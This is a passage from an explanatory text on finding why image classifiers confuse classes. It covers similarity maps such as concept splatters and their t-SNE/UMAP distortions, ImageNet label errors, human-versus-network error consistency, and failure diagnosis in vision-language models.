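Only images of the region's own concept count toward its title, which is the most specific concept that covers at least 95% of them. In an invented example, an "organism" region has 120 oaks, 72 maples and 8 cats. Oaks make up 60% of the images and trees 96%, so the title would be "tree". With 68 maples and 12 cats, trees would make up only 94%, and the title would be "organism". A title can therefore leave out up to 5% of the images counted, and those may be the ones the network confuses.

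The tool shows examples for up to nine labels with the highest relevance, with one image for each and a small bar for the label's share of the region. If the map shows words instead of images, the tool gives priority to frequent words because rare ones often mean nothing to the reader.

Selecting a region also highlights concepts in the taxonomy by a different ratio, the share of each concept's images that fall in the region. Suppose 30 of 40 photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, lie in a region with 3,000 other photographs. Tench make up only 1% of the region, so they would probably not appear among the examples. But the region contains 75% of the tench photographs, and the highlighted taxonomy shows this. The user can also draw a line around any part of the map to inspect it. Grossmann and colleagues did this for an area of Fashion-MNIST that was about 95% dresses, and found the elongated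 bags and shoes among the rest.

### Overlaps, splits and islands

When the regions of two concepts overlap, Grossmann and colleagues take it as a sign that the network may not tell the concepts apart. If one concept splits into several regions, the network may have found a subdivision that the taxonomy lacks. It may also be responding to a spurious cue, such as a watermark or the background, or some labels may be wrong. A small island away from the rest of its class points to a rare kind of image, which may have its own cue.

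The map of Inception-V1's (GoogLeNet's) embedding of 50,000 ImageNet photographs has all three patterns. Organisms and artefacts are mostly separate, much as they were in the sorted confusion matrices of 2017. Organisms split into two large regions, one with mammals, birds and other vertebrates, and another that includes invertebrates and reptiles. Vehicles lie apart from the other artefacts. One small, separate cluster contains photographs of fish in people's hands.

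Grossmann and colleagues went back to Fashion-MNIST to check whether such patterns are related to mistakes. They measured each class's separation from the others as the share of its images that lay closer to the centre of their own class than to the centre of any other. Across the ten classes, this share correlated with the network's accuracy at 0.85 when they measured it on the map and 0.91 in the full embedding space.

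Ten classes are very few for estimating a correlation. The usual way to get a confidence interval is to transform r with the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which turns 0.85 into 1.26, with a standard error of 1/√(10 − 3), or 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives 0.52 and 2.00, and transforming these back gives a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.96. The same calculation for 0.91 gives 0.66 to 0.98. The relationship is probably real but may be only moderately strong, and the difference between the map and the full space may be due to chance. The calculation also treats the classes as independent, which isn't quite true, since shirts that lie among the T-shirts can lower the scores of both classes.

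The correlation also doesn't test the splatters themselves, because the measure uses distances to class centres, not the outlined regions. If a class splits into two distant groups, its centre lies between them, so the class can score badly even if the network never mislabels it.

The class with the lowest accuracy, "shirt", gives more direct evidence. It had two regions on the map, one overlapping with T-shirts and the other with pullovers. Grossmann and colleagues marked the network's mistakes on the map, and most were where regions overlapped. They then picked 25 pictures at random from each shirt region. All the shirts from one had long sleeves, and all those from the other had short sleeves or none.

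Random samples are a good safeguard because hand-picked pictures could have supported almost any difference. Even with no exceptions among 25 pictures, a region could still contain up to about 11% exceptions, since a random sample of 25 would then show none about 5% of the time (0.89^25 ≈ 0.05). This is good evidence that the two groups of shirts differ in sleeve length. It doesn't establish that the sleeves cause the network to mistake short-sleeved shirts for T-shirts and long-sleeved ones for pullovers. The two groups may also differ in other ways, such as their overall outline, and nobody edited the sleeves to test whether they were the cause.

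### What four people found

Grossmann and colleagues asked four people to think aloud while exploring a map. Each session began with an introduction to similarity maps and a demonstration of the tool, and lasted 45 minutes on average. Three participants explored the ImageNet map. The fourth, a plant scientist with no particular knowledge of machine learning, explored a map of 1,360 photographs of 17 kinds of flowers, with a botanical taxonomy.

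| Participant | What they noticed | Reason they suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student in data science | Pianos, marimbas and accordions are similar to the network | They look alike |
| Science communicator | Whales, sea lions and megaliths overlap | Similar texture |
| Senior researcher in multimedia retrieval | Some structures lie among the organisms | Coils look like snails, and honeycombs look like insects' eyes |
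| Plant scientist | Buttercups overlap with cowslips, and coltsfoot is close to dandelions | Too much attention to colour and camera angle, too little to how the flowers are arranged on the stem |

The science communicator also found the cluster of photographs of fish held in people's hands, and said the map revealed similarities he would never have thought of, such as between some fish and aeroplanes. The multimedia researcher noticed that some photographs of objects also contain an animal or a person. He also found mislabelled photographs of cats and dogs, and was surprised by how many photographs of dogs ImageNet contains.

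Grossmann and colleagues conclude that their users could find spurious cues and characterise reasons for potential confusion, but the study supports the weaker claim that people can use the tool to come up with reasons. The researchers recorded what the participants said but didn't test whether it was true, for example by changing the texture of a megalith. A later section covers controlled studies by other researchers of whether such reasons are correct. The explanation for the fish has the most support, since earlier studies had found that networks recognise tench partly by the fingers of the people holding them. The problem with coltsfoot and dandelions was also already known.

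The study had no comparison group that used an ordinary similarity map or a folder of mislabelled photographs, so we can't tell how much the splatters contributed. Four participants with different backgrounds and two data sets are also too few to show how often people find anything useful.

The features in the flower map came from a network trained on ImageNet, which had seen only one of the 17 kinds of flower, the daisy. Overlapping regions on the map show that features learned from other photographs fail to separate certain flowers. They don't show that the network mislabels those flowers, because it had no label for most of them. The plant scientist was still confident that the network had learned to separate the flowers rather well.

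The tool also covers word2vec, but nobody in the study explored words. Grossmann and colleagues matched the word2vec vocabulary to WordNet, which left about 55,000 words. Their own example shows regions for topics such as plants, medical terms and household items, with physical things mostly apart from abstract ones. A reader can learn little from this about confusion between words, because opposites such as "hot" and "cold" would probably share a topic.

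### Text labels and topological maps

Text datasets often have many labels that are hard to distinguish, such as the different requests that customers send to a company. Some earlier tools compare labels two at a time, which quickly becomes impractical because 100 labels form 4,950 pairs. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (Battogtokh, Xing and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SemLa, a tool that places the texts of all labels on one map of the model's embedding space.

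Next to the map, SemLa lists the confusions in a table that users can sort by frequency. Users can also view two groups of texts side by side, such as those that belong to a label and those the model gives that label. If most of the confused texts contain the word "card", the user can check whether the correctly labelled ones contain it just as often. Concept splatters has no such comparison. The data science student in that study asked for one because the tool showed him what two overlapping concepts had in common but not how they differed.

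Battogtokh and colleagues developed SemLa over a year with six language-processing experts. Three of them evaluated a first version, and five evaluated the final one. The experts considered it useful for checking models and labels, but one of them had helped to design it from the beginning, so his opinion is not independent. Battogtokh and colleagues distinguish explanations that people find believable from those that match how the model works, and the experts' approval is mainly evidence that SemLa's explanations are believable.

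A topological map shows which clusters of inputs overlap, instead of giving every input a position. Grossmann and colleagues mention a method by Rathore and others that sorts embeddings into overlapping clusters, draws one node per cluster and connects two nodes when their clusters overlap. If a cluster of oaks and a cluster of maples shared 15 photographs, a line would connect them, and those 15 photographs would be the ones to look at. The line means the same thing wherever the nodes are on the page, whereas two groups on a similarity map may be next to each other only because there was no better place for them. But a topological map still depends on how the clusters are made, because larger or looser clusters overlap more.

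### What t-SNE keeps and what it loses

Both concept splatters and SemLa rely on the layout of the points. How far one can trust it depends on the projection method, and researchers understand t-SNE best. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how it works. For an input i with embedding x_i, t-SNE gives every other input j a probability of being its neighbour:

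p(j|i) = exp(−|x_i − x_j|² / 2σ_i²) / S_i

where S_i is the sum of the same exponential over all inputs other than i, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number σ_i determines how quickly the probability falls with distance. t-SNE chooses it separately for each input to match the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that matter. It then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) and rescales the result to get one value p_ij per pair.

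On the map, where the inputs have the positions y_i and y_j, the corresponding value is

q_ij = (1 / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)) / T

where T is the sum of the same fraction over all pairs. t-SNE starts from some initial arrangement and moves the points step by step to make the values q_ij as similar as possible to p_ij. The measure of similarity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises placing true neighbours far apart more heavily than placing strangers close together.

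These formulas lose information about distance. Suppose an oak has just two neighbours, another oak at distance 1 and a maple at distance 2, and 2σ² = 1. The exponentials are e^−1 and e^−4, so the other oak gets 95% of the probability. If we add 100 to both squared distances, the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. Both exponentials shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the other oak still gets 95%. t-SNE therefore treats the two cases as identical, even though the maple is twice as far away as the other oak in the first case and only about 1.5% farther in the second.

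Bergam and colleagues turned this into a proof about clusters. They measure how distinct a cluster is with the silhouette score. For each input, a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster, b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster, and the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

In the example, adding 100 to the squared distances lowers the oak's score from 0.5 to about 0.015. By the theorem, for any clustered data set there is another whose average score is as close to zero as one likes and for which t-SNE can produce exactly the same maps. A map with perfectly distinct clusters can therefore come from data with almost no separation.

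Conversely, they proved that any two maps t-SNE can produce can come from two nearly identical data sets. Starting with 200 points at equal distances from one another, they changed the distances by no more than about 1% and got maps with completely different shapes. Points in an embedding with many dimensions can also be nearly equidistant, because distances between random points become more equal as the number of dimensions grows.

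The map still has some uses despite the proof. Adding a constant to all squared distances doesn't change their order, so each input keeps the same nearest neighbours. A t-SNE map can correctly show maples as an oak's nearest neighbours and still exaggerate how far this group is from the next. Earlier work also proved that t-SNE shows clusters if the data contains sufficiently well-separated ones.

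The exact copies in the proof may also need nearly as many dimensions as there are points. A network whose embeddings have 1,000 entries could not produce such a copy for 50,000 images. But the problem also occurs without exact copies. Bergam and colleagues drew random points from two groups in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the true distances became more and more alike, but the maps hardly changed.

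Small islands are also less informative than they look. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't place a single point farther from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme that point is in the data. In practice, it often places far outliers inside a cluster. In a sample of 5,050 bank customers, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudsters with everyone else. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that projects the data onto its directions of greatest variation, kept them mostly apart.

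The position of an added point can affect the map more than its distance from the other points. Bergam and colleagues took RoBERTa embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 220 points designed to be near neighbours of many articles halved the silhouette score of the five news topics on the map. Adding 1,100 far outliers did not have this effect. An ordinary data set is unlikely to contain points designed this way, but the experiment shows that a cluster can fade from the map while the embeddings of its members stay the same.

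None of these theorems covers UMAP, the method behind concept splatters. In experiments by Bergam and colleagues, UMAP also produced similar-looking maps for clearly and barely clustered data, although the clusters moved around. It was just as unstable as t-SNE when all distances were nearly equal, but adding a single point did less damage. UMAP probably has similar weaknesses, but nobody has proved how severe they can get.

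### Hidden confusions and invented islands

A map can hide confusions, and this may be its most harmful distortion for someone looking for them. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, made t-SNE maps from the embeddings of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For some ambiguous photographs, the network divided its probability among several classes. But t-SNE placed many of these photographs inside neat, well-separated clusters, so a person looking at the map would have concluded that the network had no trouble with them.

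Liu and colleagues traced the cause with an artificial example. They took points from two overlapping groups, added one more point and moved it gradually from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. On the map, it stayed with the first group and then jumped to the second between 47% and 48% of the way. t-SNE had no stable position for it in the middle. An oak whose embedding lies halfway between the oaks and the maples would likewise appear on the map with one group or the other.

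The same effect can hide pictures that don't belong to any class. When Liu and colleagues added photographs of textures, which are not among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, some of them appeared on the map inside the clusters for deer, trucks and automobiles. In the embedding itself, these pictures lay between the textures and the CIFAR-10 classes, so any similarity between, say, fabric and deer was much weaker than it looked on the map.

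With a low perplexity, t-SNE also makes the opposite error and splits continuous groups into many small islands, which appear in arbitrary places even if the data has no clusters. Someone who examines an island will probably find something its few photographs share, since any small set of photographs has something in common.

Maps can also change from one run to the next, because both methods use random numbers. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly with the same settings on each of 31 data sets, up to 1,000 times for the smaller ones. They shifted, rotated and scaled the maps to match as closely as possible, then measured the remaining differences. Some data sets gave almost the same map every time, but for others, such as a set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed.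 Concept splatters computes its main map once, when the server starts, so a user sees only one run.

A map can stay the same from run to run and still be wrong. Nylund and colleagues also ran UMAP on points drawn from a single bell-shaped cloud in three dimensions, which has no clusters. The maps showed dense and sparse patches that came from random noise, and these patches hardly changed over 1,000 runs. Seeing the same cluster in two runs is therefore weak evidence that it exists in the data.

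### How people misread maps

A person can infer too much even from a faithful map. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contained such maps. The most common task, in 65% of the papers, was comparing clusters. Many authors interpreted the distance between clusters, which t-SNE and UMAP don't preserve reliably. Others gave meaning to the axes, or divided a map into quadrants and treated each as a group. Some ran statistical tests on the projected points, and such tests count separation as evidence even if the projection created it.

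The review doesn't report how many of the 71 papers made each mistake. It excludes computer science, and most of the papers used PCA, where distances and axes do have some meaning. So it doesn't show how often researchers misread maps of neural networks, but the mistakes would be just as easy to make there. Grossmann and colleagues chose UMAP partly because they think it preserves the overall arrangement well, while Cashman and colleagues cite several studies that warn against interpreting distances between clusters in UMAP. On the ImageNet map, one can therefore ask why some fish are in the same place as aeroplanes, but the large gap between two other groups needs no explanation until somebody has measured it in the embedding space.

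Many of the papers in the review didn't report settings such as the perplexity. Cashman and colleagues point out that authors could have tried several values and kept the one that suited their hypothesis. The bandwidth and threshold of concept splatters could be chosen in the same way.

### Checking the map against the embedding

Concept splatters lets the user select a concept and compute a new map from its images alone. Every neighbour of an image then belongs to the same concept, and the method can use the whole map to separate them. Overlaps that arose only because 1,000 classes had to share two dimensions may disappear. Two participants in the user study valued this option highly. The science communicator found it slightly disorienting, because the fish in people's hands were much closer to the other fish on the new map than on the first. The wide gap on the first map was therefore not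 a reliable measure of how unusual these photographs are. The second map is also a projection, though, and can be distorted too.

A more direct check avoids the map. Van der Hoorn and colleagues examine the links that t-SNE and UMAP compute before they place any points. For each input, they define

precision = total weight of links to inputs with the same label / total weight of all links

Suppose an oak has links of weight 0.6 and 0.3 to other oaks, and 0.9 and 0.2 to maples. Its precision, the share of its link weight that goes to other oaks, is (0.6 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.45. If most oaks have precision this low, oaks and maples are already mixed in the neighbour links, and an overlap on the map reflects this. If precision is high but the classes still overlap on the map, the method created the overlap when it placed the points.

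Precision alone favours small neighbourhoods, because an input whose only link is to another input of its class scores a perfect 1. Van der Hoorn and colleagues add recall, which measures how many of the other inputs with the same label are linked to the input. A class with high precision and low recall may break up into several islands. One can compute both measures without drawing a map and use them to choose the number of neighbours. Low precision doesn't prove that the network mislabels anything, because inputs with close embeddings can get different labels, as the invented classes A and B did. One also has to check the labels the network gives.

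The two scores by Liu and colleagues find unreliable points on a finished map and don't need labels. To compute the perturbation score, they change one input by a moderate amount, keep all the other points where they are and measure how far that input's point moves on the map. A point that jumps to another cluster probably lies between the two clusters. A randomly chosen texture photograph has a higher score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph from the same cluster about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With all the shortcuts, the calculation takes about half a second per image on a laptop, or roughly 40 minutes for 5,000 images.

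The singularity score measures how sensitive a point is to a tiny change, and helps detect false islands. If points with high scores are scattered all over the map, the perplexity is probably too low. Liu and colleagues recommend raising it until the highest scores stop falling quickly. Raising it much further may merge distinct clusters.

Nylund and colleagues suggest combining many runs into an ensemble by lining up the maps and placing each point at its median position. The combined map was about as accurate as one from a single run on most measures of quality. An ellipse around each point can show how much its position varied between runs. If the ellipses of a group of shirts reach into both the T-shirts and the pullovers, there is little point in looking for a reason why the shirts lie next to one or the other.

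Nylund and colleagues deal with stable but false patterns by adding a little random noise to the embeddings before each run, or by leaving out some of the inputs. Patterns that depend on small accidents in the data then tend to blur. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced false patterns without much loss of quality on average. Larger amounts often improved the overall arrangement but damaged the relationships between close neighbours, which matter most for finding out why a network treats two particular photographs as similar. They have not yet tested whether people who see these ensembles draw fewer wrong conclusions than people who see a single map.

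## Does the fault lie in the labels, the data or the network?

Some images labeled "oak" that a network classifies as maples may really show mislabeled maples, and others may show both trees. In such cases there may be nothing in the network to explain, so it makes sense to check the labels and images before looking for a feature that misled the network.

### Seven candidate causes

| Candidate cause | Sign that points to it |
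|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Careful reviewers reject the given label and often prefer the network's |
| Classes that overlap by definition | Reviewers accept both labels for the same object, and no network separates the classes much better than chance |
| Several objects in one image | The network's label names another object in the picture |
| Fine distinctions | Most people confuse the two classes, but specialists don't |
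| Spurious cues | The mistakes are concentrated in images where the cue is misleading, and editing the cue changes the label |
| Too few examples of one class | The network takes the rare class for the common one much more often than the reverse, and extra examples reduce this |
| Limits of the network | The confusion persists with correct labels and plenty of examples, or the network ignores information needed for the distinction |

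Different causes can produce the same pattern of errors. ResNet-50 mistakes flatfish for men more often than the reverse, which can happen when one class has fewer training images than the other. But CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in every class, so the anglers in the flatfish photos are a better explanation.

### How ImageNet got its labels

Researchers have studied wrong and ambiguous labels most closely in ImageNet. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) traces many of the problems to the way the dataset was collected. ImageNet's makers took class names from WordNet, searched the web for each name and used that name as the proposed label for the pictures they found. Paid workers then looked at a grid of pictures for one class and selected those that contained such an object. The workers never had to choose between classes and didn't know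 what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, so a picture of one breed that came up in a search for another could easily pass.

Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet test photographs, ten per class, and asked people to choose between labels. People can't choose among 1,000 classes at once, so the researchers first combined the five highest-scoring labels from each of ten models with the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 labels per picture. One group of workers judged each label separately, which usually left fewer than five plausible ones. A second group saw the remaining labels side by side, picked one for each distinct object and said which object was the main one.

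In 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures, the workers found objects from two or more classes. All the models tested were roughly 10% less accurate on these pictures. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers counted the label of any object in the picture as correct, so the models had mostly identified something that was there.

For 650 of these pictures, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. The models still gave the ImageNet label far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. For example, pictures in the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a soldier in full uniform, and people consider the uniform the main object. Tsipras and colleagues think the models learned that such pictures have the helmet label in ImageNet. If so, the models rely on a spurious cue, which a confusion matrix of the same test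 set would not reveal because the cue produces correct answers.

For some pairs of classes, the workers regularly accepted both labels for pictures of either class. The models did well on some of these pairs, which suggests that the pictures differ in ways most people don't notice. On others, even the best models stayed below 40% accuracy, and none of them separated the two classes much better than chance. Among these pairs, "rifle" and "assault rifle" overlap in meaning. For "laptop computer" and "notebook computer", the original workers had received overlapping Wikipedia links. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the web searches returned much the same pictures for both names. If so, a network could improve its score only by memorising accidental patterns in the data set.

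### How much of the error was not the network's

Workers judged a large fraction of the models' apparent mistakes to be valid labels. For the best models, they accepted the predicted label almost as often as the ImageNet label. This may overrate the models, because people who can't tell two terriers apart will accept either breed. The candidate labels also came mostly from models, so workers could not choose a correct label that no model had predicted unless it was the ImageNet label. The workers were an imperfect standard too, since the main object they chose matched the ImageNet label only about 80% of the time, even though that label was among their few options.

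In the same year, Beyer and colleagues collected new ImageNet labels for *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They estimated that the new labels removed more than half of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. They also scored the original labels against the new ones, as if they were another model's answers. Some recent models scored higher than the original labels did, so when one of these models disagrees with an original label, the disagreement is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

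Other researchers looked for individual errors. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites Northcutt and colleagues, who worked on estimating which labels are wrong, and Vasudevan and colleagues, who had experts review and sort the mistakes that remained on ImageNet. Peychev and colleagues automated this kind of sorting in 2023.

The most recent audit gives the highest estimates. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the ImageNet validation set, with people and language models working together to check repeatedly for errors. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images need more than one label and 3.8% contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for networks trained on labelled images and by 5–6% for large language models that accept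 images.

If these gains are percentage points, we can translate them into shares of the apparent error. A network that scored 88% with the old labels would lose a tenth of its 12 points of error by gaining 1.2. A language model that scored 76% would lose a quarter of its 24 points by gaining 6. (The starting scores are invented.)

Correcting 12% of the labels changes little for the first group, probably because networks trained on ImageNet learned some of its labelling habits, so the new labels also turn some of their correct answers into mistakes. If relabelling turns 5% of the answers from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong, it changes the verdict on 9% of the images but raises accuracy by only one point. A language model helped to make the new labels, so the larger gain for language models may come from sharing that model's labelling habits.

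These averages don't measure how much of a particular confusion comes from bad labels. Measuring that requires looking at the images in the relevant cell of the confusion matrix.

### Comparing the network's mistakes with people's

When people make the same mistakes as a network on the same images, the images or the class definitions are probably part of the cause, as they were for boys, girls and babies in CIFAR-100. Tsipras and colleagues compared confusion matrices for people and ResNet-50, with the ImageNet classes merged into 11 broad groups. Both people and the network confused some groups with very different meanings. The objects in these groups largely tend to appear in the same pictures, which suggests that images with several objects caused the confusion. Within the groups, people confused classes more often than the network did, especially similar classes such as dog breeds. ResNet-50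 was trained on many labelled examples of each breed, and most of the people presumably had not seen many.

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, compared how people and networks confuse blurred or noisy pictures of animals. They subtracted one confusion matrix from the other to find pairs of classes that only people or only networks confuse. The eight people saw each picture for a tenth of a second. Networks trained only on clean pictures tended to give all heavily distorted pictures the same label, but people did not. After the researchers added distorted pictures to the training, the networks' confusions became more like those of people, and their accuracy came close to human accuracy at most levels of distortion. The lack of distorted pictures in training therefore explains much of the difference. People were still more accurate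 at the highest levels of distortion, which may reflect a limit of the networks or of this particular training.

Two confusion matrices can also be identical when the mistakes have nothing in common. If a person and a network each label 10 of 50 oaks as maples, the two rows match, but the ten oaks may all be different. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore compare the answers image by image, using a measure they call error consistency. It starts from the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, c_obs. Two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree in this sense by chance on a share of

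c_exp = p₁·p₂ + (1 − p₁)·(1 − p₂)

and error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person labels 80 of 100 images correctly and a network labels 70 correctly. Both are right on 60 images and both are wrong on 10, so their observed agreement is c_obs = 0.70. By chance, we would expect agreement of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. This gives κ = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. A κ of 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict.

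The measure counts a person and a network as agreeing when both mislabel an image, even if the person takes an oak for a beech and the network takes it for a maple. To find out whether people share a particular confusion with the network, researchers need both the image-by-image comparison and the labels each gave.

Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. The average κ, which measures how much two observers err on the same pictures beyond what chance would produce, was 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. For CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, it was 0.066. Between the two networks, κ was 0.711. Since people rarely shared the networks' mistakes, most of these mistakes probably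 don't come from pictures that are hard for everyone. But all the networks had trained on ImageNet, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the training data from that of the network design.

A large gap in accuracy between the two classifiers also keeps κ low, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. Suppose the accuracies are 95% and 60%. Even if the weaker classifier fails on every image that the stronger one gets wrong, they still disagree on 35% of the images. Then c_obs = 0.65, c_exp = 0.59, and κ is only 0.15. If one classifier makes no mistakes, κ is 0 whatever the other does. When the accuracies are equal, κ is the probability that one classifier copies the other's answer, in a model where it otherwise answers independently.

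Klein and colleagues also calculated how much κ varies by chance. They repeatedly drew images at random from the results, allowing duplicates, and recomputed κ each time. In their simulations, the 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly the size of the difference an earlier study had found between people and networks. They recommend at least 1,000 images and an accuracy of around 75%. When they reanalysed the results of 52 networks from that earlier study, people still agreed with each other more than networks agreed with people. But every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking, so many of the reported differences between networks may be due to chance.

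*LAION-C* (2025) reports error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and various families of vision models, so their errors still differ. A test set seldom has close to 1,000 images for a single pair of classes. With 50 images of oaks, κ could reveal only a very large difference between people and a network.

### When rare classes collapse into common ones

The direction of a confusion is an easier clue to get, because it requires only the confusion matrix. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* uses the asymmetry index to argue that Qwen2.5-VL mistakes rare emotions for common ones because it was trained on few examples of the rare ones. In support, it reports that the model confused similar common emotions about equally in both directions. The counts below, out of 45 videos per emotion, come from the study's confusion matrix.

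| Emotions A and B | A labelled B | B labelled A | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helplessness and neutral | 25 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Disappointment and sadness | 12 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Anger and disgust | 8 | 7 | 0.02 |
| Happiness and neutral | 18 | 1 | 0.38 |
| Surprise and neutral | 13 | 0 | 0.29 |

The first three rows fit the argument, but the last two don't. Happiness and surprise are among the common emotions in this data set, yet the model labelled many happy and surprised faces neutral and almost never did the reverse. It labelled 190 of the 495 videos neutral. Perhaps it outputs "neutral" whenever it fails to detect an expression. If so, it may label helplessness neutral because helplessness is rare, because it is hard to see in a face, or both.

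The model's training data is not public, so the amount of data it saw for each emotion is also a guess. The researchers estimated it from how often each English emotion word appears in Google Books. Across the 11 emotions, this frequency correlated at 0.80 with a score that combines how many videos of an emotion the model finds and how often it is right when it names that emotion. This supports the idea that the model does worse on rare emotions, but rare words may also name subtler emotions.

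A stronger test is to change the training. The researchers trained the model further on about 1,500 videos, with equal numbers for each emotion. Accuracy rose from 27% to 33%, and the model labelled about 59 videos neutral, down from 190. But it labelled 117 videos helplessness, up from 2, and only 23 of those were correct. It also found even fewer cases of disappointment than before. The balance of the training data affects which label the model chooses in uncertain cases, but most of the mistakes changed from one wrong label to another. The comparison also lacks a model trained on an equally large unbalanced sample, so some of the improvement may come from extra training on this kind of video.

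In another experiment in the same study, the researchers shuffled the frames of each video, which destroys the order in which an expression develops. Two specialised video networks then did about 15% worse on the combined score, while Qwen2.5-VL's score hardly changed (0.245 before, 0.251 after). Qwen2.5-VL apparently makes little use of the order, so it could confuse emotions that differ mainly in how they unfold. More examples of the rare emotions would not necessarily fix this limitation.

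### Failing to see and failing to know

Models that answer questions about pictures can identify the object correctly and still not know the answer, a kind of failure that ordinary classifiers don't have. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) describe a model that placed a pale tussock moth on the East Coast of North America, although the moth is native to Europe and Asia. When they asked whether the picture showed a pale tussock moth, the model answered yes.

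Vo and colleagues built a sequence of such checks and applied it to four open models that take images and text. They used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about animals and plants. They had removed every question that any of the models could answer when shown a blank picture.

The researchers first test whether the model recognizes what is in the picture. It must answer yes to the correct name and no to three other names of the same general type, such as other mammals. If it fails, they record the case as an unknown entity. If it passes but answers the original question wrongly, they repeat the question with the name included. A correct answer this time means that the model has learned the fact but could not retrieve it from the picture. If the answer is still wrong, they record an unknown fact.

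| Outcome (range over four models) | Animals and plants | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown entity | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Known fact, not recalled from the picture | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Unknown fact | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |
| Correct answer | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% |

Most failures therefore came after the model passed the recognition check. But the check may be too easy. A model can reject three randomly chosen insects yet be unable to tell the pale tussock from a similar moth, and it may then give the facts for the wrong species. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise something too coarsely for the question. The most similar species would be better alternatives for studying confusions.

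The researchers also created failures by blurring or otherwise degrading pictures until the model no longer recognised what they showed. They then trained probes on the models' internal vectors to predict each outcome before the model answered. Each probe was scored out of 100 on how reliably it ranked the cases of interest first. The probes separated degraded pictures from unknown entities very well, scoring 97.0 compared with 31.4 for random guessing. This result may mean little for real photographs, because the probe could be detecting the artificial blur. The probes could barely separate unknown facts from facts the model failed to recall, scoring 53.5 compared with 49.8 for guessing, even though rewriting the question can reveal a difference between the two.

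Choosing a remedy according to the predicted cause raised accuracy by 31 to 39 percentage points. The remedies included a repaired picture, the name of the object, a rewritten question and a relevant fact, supplied with the help of GPT-5, a stronger model. In most cases the largest part of the gain came from the facts. The improvement is useful in practice but is weak evidence that the predicted causes were right, since a relevant fact can help whatever the reason for the mistake.

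### Several causes at once

The checks run in sequence, and each failure gets one label, based on the first check the model fails. If a model can't identify the moth and also lacks the information about where it lives, the failure is labelled "unknown entity" and the missing information goes unrecorded. Supplying the moth's name would then not be enough to get a correct answer. Vo and colleagues therefore describe their labels as practical diagnoses and warn against assuming that every error has a single source.

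Some causes are still easy to separate from the rest. A botanist can check the 20 photographs labelled oak that the invented network classified as maple. If four of them actually show maples, they belong in the maple row of the confusion matrix. That leaves 16 mistakes among 46 oaks, and the confusion rate drops from 0.40 to 0.35 without any change to the network. Photographs that contain both trees can go into a separate group.

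Causes that act together inside the network are harder to separate. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 50 oaks have the right label, and that both red leaves and a shortage of oaks in the training data contribute to the 20 mistakes. Researchers recolour the leaves in the test photographs, retrain the network with more oaks, and also try both together. They might get these numbers of oaks labelled maple:

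| Training data | Original leaves | Green leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 8 |
| With more oaks | 8 | 4 |

Each change removes 12 mistakes on its own but only 4 after the other has been made. The separate effects add up to 24 mistakes, more than there were to begin with, so the share of the confusion due to leaf colour has no single value. Anyone who tried only one of the changes would conclude that it accounts for 60% of the problem, and might blame something else for the remaining 40%.

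Editing a photograph can also fail to reveal a cue that matters. If red leaves and a garden in the background are each enough to make the network choose "maple", then an oak with both will keep the wrong label when only one is edited.

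## Which features tip the decision to the wrong class?

Recolouring the leaves in a photograph tests one cue that researchers already suspect. Many other features could have caused the error, and testing them all by hand would take too long. Researchers therefore look inside the network for the features that favoured the wrong class over the right one.

### Why wolf and not husky?

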